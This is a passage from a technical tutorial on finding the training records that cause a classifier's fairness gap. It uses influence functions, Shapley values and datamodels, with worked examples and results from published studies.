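Koh and Liang also used influence to trace errors on a small group of patients. Their model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The 20,000 training records included only 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. The problem was hard to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature marking a child. But when they scored the training records by their influence on one misclassified child, the records of the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other. The method identified the right group, though these four records were accurate and the errors came from deleting the other 20.

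The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum that training reaches. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large coefficients meets these conditions. Influence scores are less reliable for neural networks, which generally do not meet them.

### A worked example with fifteen records

The simplest useful model predicts one rate for each group. Group A has 10 records, of which 6 are positive, and group B has 5, of which 1 is positive. With squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$, the best prediction for each group is its share of positives, so $\hat\theta_A = 0.60$, $\hat\theta_B = 0.20$ and the gap is 0.40.

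Consider removing one negative record from group B. Its gradient is $\hat\theta_B - 0 = 0.20$. Five of the 15 records belong to B, so the Hessian entry for $\theta_B$ is $5/15$, and its inverse is 3. The predicted change in B's rate is $\frac{1}{15} \times 3 \times 0.20 = 0.04$, which takes it to 0.24. The true rate after retraining is $1/4 = 0.25$. The same calculation covers every record in the table:

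| Record removed | How many there are | Predicted change in the gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, group A | 6 | −0.040 | −0.044 |
| Negative, group A | 4 | +0.060 | +0.067 |
| Positive, group B | 1 | +0.160 | +0.200 |
| Negative, group B | 4 | −0.040 | −0.050 |

The estimates are close for single records, though always too small, and much worse for larger sets. Influence scores add up, so the predicted effect of removing three negative B records is three times 0.04, giving a rate of 0.32. The actual rate is $1/2 = 0.50$. The first removal raises the rate by 0.05, the second by 0.083 and the third by 0.167, because each remaining record makes up a larger share of the group. Influence functions use the Hessian of the full training set throughout, so they miss this acceleration. If the analyst removed all four negatives, the summed scores would predict a gap of 0.24 in A's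 favour, but the true gap would be 0.40 in B's favour.

As with exact retraining, the scores don't depend on whether a record is correct. All four negative B records get −0.04, even if one of them is a clerical error. Removing negative records from the group with the lower rate, or positive records from the other group, shrinks the gap by simple arithmetic. Real classifiers use more features, so scores vary more between records, but the same arithmetic still moves accurate records of this kind up the ranking.

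### Estimating the effect of larger removals

Influence functions also understate effects outside small examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 sets of records from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Many of the sets were deliberately made up of similar records, such as those that shared a feature value. Influence estimates usually understated the actual effect, often by a lot, but they ranked the sets well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The researchers measured effects on predictions and losses, not on a gap between groups, and proved that influence estimates don't always rank sets well.

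The ranking is harder to trust when the metric is a gap between groups, because the scores can understate the effect of removing records by different amounts in each group. In the fifteen-record example, suppose the analyst removes three negatives from B and two from A. The scores add up to $-0.12 + 0.12 = 0$, so the predicted change in the gap is zero. The actual rates become 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B, and the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The error is larger for B, the smaller group, and the smaller group is often the one the analyst is worried about.

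A more accurate method takes a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian after the removal. If $T$ is the removed set and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of record $i$'s loss, the parameters move by

$$\Big(\sum_{i \notin T} H_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in T} g_i.$$

For the three negative B records this gives $0.60/2 = 0.30$, so the predicted rate is exactly 0.50. Newton steps are exact for any squared loss. But each candidate set requires a new matrix inversion, and a set's score is no longer the sum of its records' scores, so the analyst can't find the most influential set by taking the highest-scoring records.

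Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper compromise. They calculate the Newton step for removing each record alone, then add the results. For logistic regression and similar models, this amounts to multiplying each ordinary influence score by $1/(1-h_k)$, where

$$h_k = \hat y_k(1-\hat y_k)\, x_k^\top (nH)^{-1} x_k$$

is the record's leverage, $x_k$ holds its features and $\hat y_k$ is its predicted probability. Leverage measures how much the model depends on that one record. In the worked example it is $1/10$ for each record in A and $1/5$ for each in B, so the factors are 1.11 and 1.25, and they turn every prediction in the table into the actual change.

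Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two methods on five image, text and sound datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training records. The rescaled scores stayed close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence typically understated them and, on a cat-versus-dog task, put the sets in the wrong order. The advantage is greatest when the model has nearly as many parameters as records, or more. On Adult, rescaling barely changes a typical score. The leverages in an unpenalised logistic regression add up to the number of coefficients, so with 100 coefficients and 32,561 records the average is about 0.003. Rescaling matters more for rare categories. If a category has its own coefficient and only five members, their average leverage is at least 0.2, so rescaling raises their scores by at least a quarter on average.

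Rescaling still omits the interaction between removed records. It predicts a rate of 0.35 after three removals from B, well short of 0.50. The method's theory assumes that different records constrain the parameters in mostly different directions, and identical records in a small group violate that assumption. In the worked example, the formal guarantee covers at most two removals.

Second-order group influence includes an approximation of this interaction. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, keep the next term in the expansion and also adjust for the weight that the remaining records gain. If a fraction $q$ of the records is removed, their estimate of the change in the parameters is

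$$\frac{1-2q}{(1-q)^2}\,\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in T} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{(1-q)^2}\,\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in T} H^{-1}H_iH^{-1}\sum_{j\in T} g_j.$$

The first part is a sum of separate contributions from each removed record. The second part multiplies each removed record's curvature by the gradients of the other removed records, so it grows when similar records are removed together. For three removals from B, with $q = 3/15$, each part contributes 0.1125 and the predicted rate is 0.425.

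| Method | B's rate after one removal | B's rate after three removals |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.240 | 0.320 |
| Rescaled influence | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| Second-order influence | 0.249 | 0.425 |
| Newton step | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Actual retraining | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Basu and colleagues tested logistic regression on handwritten digits and found that second-order estimates correlated more strongly with the results of retraining than first-order ones did. The correlation was almost always at least 40% higher when they removed more than 36% of the records at random, and at least 15% higher at every group size when they removed records of a single digit. Second-order estimates require one more multiplication by the Hessian. In a small neural network, neither version correlated significantly with retraining. Pradhan and colleagues use second-order influence to search for groups of records responsible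 for a bias, because its error is typically smaller for coherent groups than for arbitrary large portions of the data.

### Working with a Hessian too large to invert

All these methods except the full Newton step use $H^{-1}$, whose size depends on the number of parameters $d$, not the number of records $n$. Forming $H$ takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations, and inverting it takes $d^3$. For a logistic regression with 100 coefficients, the matrix has 10,000 entries and a laptop can invert it at once. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each.

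The analyst can avoid computing $H^{-1}$ because the formula uses only its product with vectors. The analyst can solve for the single vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla G(\hat\theta)$, then take its dot product with each record's gradient. Tracing one gap therefore requires solving one set of equations, however many records there are. Programs can also multiply a vector by the Hessian without storing the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

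Conjugate gradients use such multiplications to solve $Hs = \nabla G(\hat\theta)$, improving the answer at each step. LiSSA, a method based on random sampling, replaces the full dataset with small batches. Starting from $r_0 = v$, where $v = \nabla G(\hat\theta)$, it repeats

$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde H + \lambda I)\right)r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian estimated from the latest batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. The number $\lambda$ is a small amount of damping, which makes the matrix invertible when training has stopped short of a minimum. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. Koh and Liang got accurate results on 55,000 images by averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps with one image per step, which is less work than one pass through the data. Convergence can be much slower. If $\alpha$ times the smallest damped curvature is 0.001, each step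 removes only 0.1% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error, and reducing that part a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps.

EK-FAC approximates the curvature for each layer of a neural network by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two matrices have a million each. EK-FAC finds the main directions of these matrices, then uses the data to re-estimate the curvature along each combination of those directions.

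Treating all layers except the last as fixed requires the least computation. The last layer is then an ordinary logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers produce. Koh and Liang did this with an image network trained to distinguish dogs from fish.

| Method | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | One pass through all the records per step; exact after $d$ steps, and usually close much sooner | Slow on large datasets, and unreliable if the Hessian has negative curvature |
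| LiSSA | One small batch per step, often for thousands of steps; little memory | Random error, and divergence if the step size is too large |
| EK-FAC | One fit per model, after which each new gap is cheap | Ignores interactions between layers, and more computing time does not reduce the error |
| Last layer only | A Hessian for the last layer alone | Misses any effect of a record on the features learned by earlier layers |

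Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models. Their analysis assumes that EK-FAC finds the right directions and misestimates only the curvature along them, so it leaves out part of EK-FAC's error. The last-layer method can be the right choice when the developer trained only the last layer. If the whole network learned from the biased records, the method may miss the damage, because a network can encode sex or age in its features long before the last layer.

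### Gaps built on yes-or-no decisions

The chain rule applies only if the gap changes smoothly with the parameters, but most fairness metrics count decisions. Suppose the model in the worked example gives a favourable decision when the predicted rate is at least 0.5. Everyone in A gets a favourable decision and nobody in B does, so the statistical parity gap is 1. Removing one or two negative B records leaves the gap at 1, and removing a third drops it to 0. The gap's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so every record would have an influence score of zero.

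The usual remedy is to replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the model's score $s$, where a positive score means a favourable decision. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how far these substitutes can depart from the real statistical parity gap. The main danger comes from people far from the decision boundary. Take four men with scores of 9, 1, −1 and −1, and four women with scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Half of each group gets a favourable decision, so the true gap is zero. The substitutes give different answers:

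| What the analyst averages | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| The score itself | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$ | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| Steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-5s})$ | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

Averaging the score is popular because it is simple, and it is equivalent to measuring the covariance between group membership and score. But one man with a very high score can make the measured gap large when there is no real gap. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, extreme scores made up 7.6% of the test records in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS, and almost all of them belonged to people with favourable predictions.

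The substitute also determines how much each person's prediction counts in the attribution. If the analyst averages scores, a training record that moves someone from 9 to 8 counts as much as one that moves someone across the boundary. With an ordinary sigmoid, the person at 9 has about 1/2,000 the weight of a person on the boundary. Steeper sigmoids match real decisions more closely, but a handful of borderline people then almost entirely determine the training records' scores. With the steep sigmoid in the table, a person at 1 has about 1/38 the weight of a person on the boundary.

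If a smooth substitute is within $\gamma$ of the real decision for every person, the gap computed from it is within $2\gamma$ of the real gap. That condition usually fails for borderline people, so the analyst should compute both gaps before scoring any records and choose another substitute if they disagree. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* offers a different kind of assurance.

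The 2025 paper bounds the real statistical parity gap for models whose training keeps the smooth gap below a fixed limit. The bound does not apply to ordinary classifiers, which are trained without that limit.

Some evidence suggests that smoothing only for scoring can work. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner, and did not change its parameters afterward. Influence scores computed from the original loss greatly overstated the effect of removing records. Scores computed from a slightly rounded loss had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original loss. With much heavier rounding, the correlation was 0.91. That test used a loss with one corner, whereas a decision threshold is a jump, which is harder to approximate.

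### Scoring records for their effect on fairness

Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, studied classifiers whose training already includes a penalty for unfairness. Training minimises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times a smooth gap, and they assume that this gap is an average of separate contributions $\phi_i$ from each record. They then approximate removal by undoing one small training step of size $\eta$, without using the Hessian. The change in the model's output $f$ for person $j$ when record $i$ is removed is about

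$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,\Theta(x_i,x_j)\left[\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f} + \lambda\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial f}\right],$$

where $\Theta(x_i,x_j)$ is the dot product of the gradients of the model's outputs for the two people. It is large when a training step on one person also changes the prediction for the other. The first term in the brackets is the record's influence through accuracy, and the second is its influence through the fairness penalty.

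For their version of statistical parity, the second term is $+\lambda$ for a record in the favoured group and $-\lambda$ for a record in the other. This term doesn't depend on the label, so correcting a wrong label wouldn't change it. For equal opportunity, the term is zero for every record with a negative label. Their smooth gap also has a weakness when groups differ in size, because it divides each group's total by the size of the whole dataset. If every person in Adult had a score of 0.5, the gap would still be about 0.17 because the dataset has more men. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their Adult experiment by resampling the data to balance the groups and labels.

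Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the records with the least fairness influence and retraining with the penalty. On Adult, the gap fell substantially once less than 40% of the data remained, while random deletion left it high. Accuracy held up until about 20% remained, and below 10% the gap became large again. On celebrity photographs, the gap also shrank as they deleted more records, but accuracy dropped sharply below 20%. On the online comments, predictions became uninformative below 20%. These results show that the scores carry information about fairness, but not that the highest-scoring records caused the original gap, because the researchers kept those records and relied on the penalty to make the model fairer.

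In *DIVINE*, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) addressed the tracing question more directly by replacing $G$ in the influence formula with a fairness metric. Their metric adds the difference in true positive rates between two groups to the difference in true negative rates, so it ranges from 0 to 2. They first tried it on a toy dataset with four points at the corners of a square. The top two points were negative and the bottom two positive, and the left two were in group 1 and the right two in group 2. A fifth point, negative and in group 1, lay far to the top left. A logistic regression classified all five correctly, with an unfairness of 0.

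Bhatt and colleagues then added a positive group 1 point at the top right, among the negatives. The new model made only one error, but its unfairness rose to 1. The error must have been in group 2, which had one record of each label, so a single mistake there changes a rate from 1 to 0. Ranking by influence on the loss put the distant but correctly classified point first, while ranking by influence on unfairness put the added point first. The test has only six points and one planted fault, but it shows why the choice of $G$ matters. An analyst who uses the loss to look for the source of a gap could easily find an unrelated outlier instead.

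On real data, the records that plain influence ranked highest were often near-copies of each other. In a dataset of law students, the eight records that contributed most to unfairness were seven men and one woman, mostly with low admission test scores, all of whom had passed their first year. Bhatt and colleagues then chose records to maximise

$$\sum_{i \in S} I_i + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(S),$$

where $I_i$ is a record's importance, $\mathcal{R}(S)$ is higher when the chosen set $S$ contains less similar records, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. They built the set greedily, adding at each step the record that raised the total most. The new list of eight kept three of the low-scoring students who had passed and added five women with good grades who had failed. An analyst who read only the first list would have missed that second kind of record entirely.

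Even the first list was a poor guide to the longer ranking it came from. When Bhatt and colleagues removed the top 5% of records by plain influence, 80% of the removed records were women's. On COMPAS, deleting the top 10% by plain influence still cut unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%, but both figures were measured on the training data, so they may overstate the improvement for new people.

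## Scoring records by training on many subsets of the data

Influence functions, like exact leave-one-out effects, can miss near-identical records that together produce most of the gap. Two families of methods avoid this problem by considering many subsets of the data. Data Shapley averages a record's contribution over subsets of every size. Datamodels are simple functions that predict a model's output from the list of records in its training set.

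### Why duplicates defeat leave-one-out

Suppose two branches of a bank each submit the same biased batch of loan records. Call the copies A and B. A classifier trained without either copy has no gap. Adding either copy produces a gap of 10 percentage points, and adding the second changes nothing. Removing only A from the full data leaves B in place, so A's leave-one-out effect is zero. B's is zero for the same reason, although removing both would close the gap.

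The Shapley value credits each batch with its average contribution over the possible orders of adding them:

| Order | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The two values add up to the whole gap, but a value of 5 points does not predict the effect of a single deletion. Deleting only A changes nothing, and the gap shrinks only if the analyst also finds and deletes B.

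### The Shapley value of a fairness gap

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treated training records as the players and the model's performance as the winnings. To trace a bias, the analyst replaces performance with the gap. If $F(S)$ is the gap of a classifier trained on the subset $S$, the value of record $z_i$ is

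$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z_i\}} \frac{F(S\cup\{z_i\})-F(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of each size, so every size gets the same total weight, $1/n$. Leave-one-out uses only the largest size. A positive value means that adding the record tends to widen the gap, whereas a positive leave-one-out effect means that removing it widens the gap, so the two measures have opposite sign conventions.

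Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for dividing a result fairly among training records. A record that never changes the result gets zero, two records that always contribute equally get equal values, and when a result is the sum of two others, each record's value is the sum of its values for those two. Only this formula meets all three conditions, up to a constant factor. The last condition makes it easier to compute values for many fairness metrics. For example, a record's value for the equal opportunity gap between men and women is its value for the men's true positive rate minus its value for the women's. This shortcut doesn't work for worst-group accuracy or the absolute size of a gap, because neither is a sum.

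A record's Shapley value can differ greatly from the effect of removing it, even without duplicates. In the fifteen-record example used for influence functions, group B has one positive and four negative records, and the model predicts the group's share of positives, or zero when no B record is present. If the positive record is the $k$-th of the five to be added, it raises B's rate from 0 to $1/k$. Its average contribution to the rate is $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15)/5 \approx 0.457$, so its Shapley value for the gap is −0.457. Removing it from the full data would widen the gap by only 0.200. The Shapley value is larger in magnitude because the average gives tiny training sets as much weight as large ones, and one record can change the result much more in a tiny set.

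### Estimating the values

An exact calculation needs a model for every subset. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, proposed several approximations to avoid this exponential cost. Ghorbani and Zou's own approximation, truncated Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Put the records in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain after each, and note how much the result changes.
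3. Once the result is within a set tolerance of the full-data result, count every remaining contribution in that order as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each record's contributions until the averages settle.

At one second per training run, one complete order on Adult takes about nine hours, and 100 orders take 38 days. Stopping each order after the first quarter of the records would cut the total to nine or ten days. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests on synthetic data, values from orders stopped at that point had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with values from complete orders. They could check the method against exact values only on datasets of 4 to 14 records, where the correlations were between 0.984 and 0.995.

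Truncation is riskier for a gap than for accuracy. Accuracy usually rises to its final value and stays there, whereas a gap can pass through its final value early and keep changing. If the full-data gap is 0.19 and the tolerance is 0.03, the pass stops at the first partial model with a gap between 0.16 and 0.22, even if adding more records would have raised the gap to 0.30 before it fell again.

Ghorbani and Zou also offer a gradient version, which makes a single pass through the data and scores each record by how much the model's performance changes after the training step on that record. On synthetic data, its scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with those from truncated Monte Carlo for logistic regression, but on two image datasets the correlations were 0.57 and 0.62.

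Scoring groups of records also saves time. Ghorbani and Zou divided 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by age, race and gender, so each order needed at most 146 trainings. Groups of older patients had higher values than groups of younger patients, and groups of racial minorities had lower values. These values measured contributions to overall accuracy. A group with few patients can contribute little to overall accuracy, so a low value is not evidence that its records are bad.

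Their most relevant experiment for bias used a classifier that predicts gender from face photographs. They retrained its last layer on a dataset in which 21% of the people were women and 5% were Black, and valued each image by its contribution to accuracy on a second dataset balanced by sex and skin colour. All the images with negative values showed men, and the most valuable 20% showed women. After they deleted the images with negative values and weighted the rest by value, accuracy on 400 balanced test images rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. They did not report the gap in accuracy between men and women, so the experiment shows only that values computed on balanced data favour the under-represented group.

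*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) described Data Shapley as increasingly recognised as a standard tool for evaluating data quality, particularly in health care. However, the method still required too much computation for most large models.

### A shortcut through nearest neighbours

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method, FairShap, replaces the classifier with a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts a person's label from the $k$ most similar training records. For each held-out person $j$, it sorts the training records from nearest to farthest and works inwards from the farthest:

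$$\Phi_{n,j} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_n=y_j]}{n}, \qquad \Phi_{i,j} = \Phi_{i+1,j} + \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i=y_j]-\mathbf{1}[y_{i+1}=y_j]}{\max(k,i)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_{i,j}$ is the Shapley value of record $i$ for classifying person $j$ correctly. For example, if $k=1$ and a high earner's three neighbours, from nearest to farthest, have high, low and high incomes, the farthest record gets $1/3$, the middle one gets $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and the nearest gets $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. The values add up to 1 because the rule classifies this person correctly. A record's Shapley value for the equal opportunity gap is its average value over high-earning men minus its average value over high-earning women.

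FairShap took about 13 seconds to score 34,189 Adult records against 7,326 held-out people. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver then gave more weight to the records that favoured the disadvantaged group, retrained a gradient boosting classifier (a sum of many small decision trees), and averaged the results over 50 data splits. They compared FairShap with an older method that gives the same weight to everyone with the same protected attribute and label.

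| Dataset and attribute | Equal opportunity gap, no reweighting | FairShap | Same weight within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Adult, race | 0.164 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.158 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.184 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.107 | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| German Credit, age | 0.224 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

Both methods work, but individual scores add little on Adult, where accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.0% with either method. The Adult classifier was already weak, and its gap between men and women was many times the 6 points that Chen and colleagues measured with a random forest. On German Credit, a table of loan applicants, the model that was fairer for age was a much worse classifier. Its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, fell from 0.524 to 0.373.

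The simple method may do so well because much of a record's score reflects only its group and label, which the analyst could read directly from the table. On German Credit, a related FairShap score that also counts false positives was higher for women than for men among people with good credit, and higher for men than for women among people with bad credit. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver also found that deleting the lowest-scoring records, about 5% of COMPAS or 10% of German Credit, made the classifier significantly fairer. They compared this with random deletion, influence functions and accuracy-based values, but not with deletion by group and label alone, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the scores identify the right individuals within a group.

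### Tracing values back to the source tables

Errors usually enter the data before preprocessing steps such as joining tables, filling in missing values and scaling columns. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2024) describes Datascope, a system that gives Shapley values to rows of the source tables instead of rows of the finished training table.

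Datascope records which source rows each finished row came from. Every source row has a variable that is 1 if the row is present and 0 if not, and every finished row has a formula in those variables. If a loan application joins to a credit-history row, the formula is the product of their two variables, so the finished row exists only when both are present. For any subset of the source rows, Datascope can use the formulas to work out which finished rows remain without rerunning the pipeline. Steps that depend on the whole table, such as subtracting a column's average, don't fit this scheme, so Datascope approximates: it calculates the average once on the full data and keeps it fixed. Most of about 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft users fitted the scheme directly or with this approximation.

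Datascope then uses the nearest-neighbour shortcut in place of the real classifier. On an updated version of the Adult task, it took 1.5 seconds to score the data for a pipeline ending in boosted trees. Truncated Monte Carlo took 55 seconds with 10 random orders and 611 seconds with 100, and found wrong labels about as well as Datascope did.

Fairness was harder to score because Karlaš and colleagues measured it as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, which is not a sum. They therefore used the full data to decide once which rate and which groups to compare. In their experiments, they flipped about half the labels, then restored the correct ones in order of score. The earlier version of the work, *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022), reports that the model trained on fully corrected data was unfair, and that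 repairing labels in the order that most helped accuracy could increase unfairness. Recomputing the fairness scores after each round of repairs worked best. It kept the gap small until near the end, when most of the remaining repairs widened it.

A source row that a filter always deletes gets a value of zero, so the analyst still needs the counts by group at each step. *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values* (Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues, 2025) later applied the approach to recommender systems.

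### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel predicts what a classifier would output for one case, given the subset $S$ of records in its training set. The usual form is linear:

$$\hat f_z(S) = \sum_{i\in S} \tau(z)_i.$$

Each training record $i$ has a weight $\tau(z)_i$ for case $z$, and the predicted output for $z$ is the sum of the weights of the records in the training subset. The output is normally the margin, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A record with a negative weight therefore makes the classifier less confident in the correct label.

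The direct way to find the weights is to train many models on random subsets of the data and regress the output on which records were present. For the two duplicate batches, with the gap as the output, a fit that counts all four subsets equally gives each batch a weight of 5, with a constant of 2.5. The fitted function correctly predicts that removing both batches lowers the gap by 10 points, but it also predicts that removing one lowers it by 5, when the true change is zero. A linear function has no term for the overlap between two records, so it splits their joint effect between them, as the Shapley value does.

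TRAK estimates the weights from gradients, which takes far fewer trained models. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, give the steps:

1. Train a model on the data.
2. Draw a random matrix $P$ with one row per model parameter and $k$ columns, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of parameters.
3. For every training record and held-out case, compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters and multiply it by $P^\top$. This gives a short vector $g$ of $k$ numbers.
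4. Compute the weight of record $i$ for case $z$:

$$\tau(z)_i = g(z)^\top\Big(\sum_{j} g_j g_j^\top\Big)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in record $i$'s own label.

5. Repeat with other trained models and average the weights.

The formula has the form of an influence function. TRAK in effect treats the network as a logistic regression whose features are the projected gradients. The last factor gives less weight to records that the model already fits with confidence. It is computed from the training record here, following the logistic regression derivation, although Jain and colleagues print it with the held-out case instead.

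The projection makes the matrix small enough to invert. Projecting to 4,000 numbers, for example, leaves a matrix with 16 million entries, however many parameters the network has. Most of the computation goes into training the models. Jain and colleagues trained 100 models, each on half of the data, according to their preprint, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024).

### D3M: removing the records that hurt the worst group

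Jain and colleagues used TRAK to improve worst-group accuracy. Their method, D3M, needs to know the groups of the held-out validation cases but not of the training records, which are usually far more numerous. It has four steps:

1. Average the weights $\tau(z)$ over the validation cases in each group $g$. The result, $\tau(g)_i$, estimates how much training record $i$ helps that group.
2. Combine the groups into one score per record, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

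$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}}.$$

3. Remove every training record with a negative score.
4. Retrain on what remains.

Step 2 weights the groups with a softmax of their losses. With $\beta = 0$ all groups count equally, and with a very large $\beta$ only the worst group counts. Jain and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ throughout, so four groups with losses of 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 would get weights of 0.45, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17. A record whose effects on these groups are −3, 1, 2 and 1 then scores about −0.62, so D3M removes it. With equal weights the score would be +0.25 and D3M would keep the record.

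They tested D3M on four tasks in which a group attribute is misleadingly associated with the label. Two use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA-Age, the classifier predicts whether a person is young or old, and the training data contain too many young women and old men. In CelebA-Blond, it predicts whether a person is blond, and 94% of the blond people are women. Waterbirds is the dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "not" are more common in the contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

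| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
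| Balancing by deletion | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that the first one got wrong. D3M beats it on every task. D3M loses to last-layer retraining only on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 images from the worst group and the training set has 56. Last-layer retraining fits the model to those validation images directly, so it has more to learn from. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group during training, beats D3M on CelebA-Blond and MultiNLI. The table has no error bars, so a difference such as 90.0 against 90.6 means little, and the paper's appendix gives 75.5 instead of 76.0 for D3M on MultiNLI. On the image tasks, D3M's improvements over ordinary training are far too large for that to matter. The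 average of all the groups' accuracies also rose on every task, so the improvements didn't come at the expense of the other groups taken together.

CelebA-Age gives the best evidence that the scores identify particular harmful records. Its training set has 40,000 images from the over-represented groups and 10,000 from the others, so balancing them by deletion would mean removing 30,000. D3M got a better result by removing about 10,000. When Jain and colleagues removed the same number of over-represented images at random, worst-group accuracy improved less, so the choice of images mattered as well as the change in proportions. The removed images were about a fifth of the training set, though Jain and colleagues describe the harmful records as a small number. The rule of removing every image with a negative score takes out slightly more images than is best.

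They then used CelebA's other annotations to see what kinds of images had the lowest scores. The worst categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. Removing the five worst categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, a little over 60% of the improvement from removing individual images.

Jain and colleagues report that a large fraction of the flagged images they inspected were mislabelled, such as a platinum blond person annotated as having grey hair. That error cannot have caused the bias, because the classifier was trained only on the photographs and age labels. A wrong age label could have caused it, but they don't report how many of the errors were in the age labels. An analyst who finds such a cluster should check the training labels before deleting any images, since correcting a wrong label keeps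 the photograph in the training set.

### Auto-D3M: finding the groups as well

Often nobody has recorded the groups even for the validation data. No method can solve this problem in general. For any classifier that makes mistakes, someone could define a group consisting only of those mistakes, and its accuracy would be zero. Auto-D3M assumes that the groups of interest rely on different training records from everyone else. For each class it does the following:

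1. Stack the weights $\tau(z)$ into a matrix, with one row per validation case and one column per training record.
2. Find the matrix's first principal component, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
3. Measure how far each row lies along that direction, and split the cases into two groups at a threshold.
4. Run D3M with these groups.

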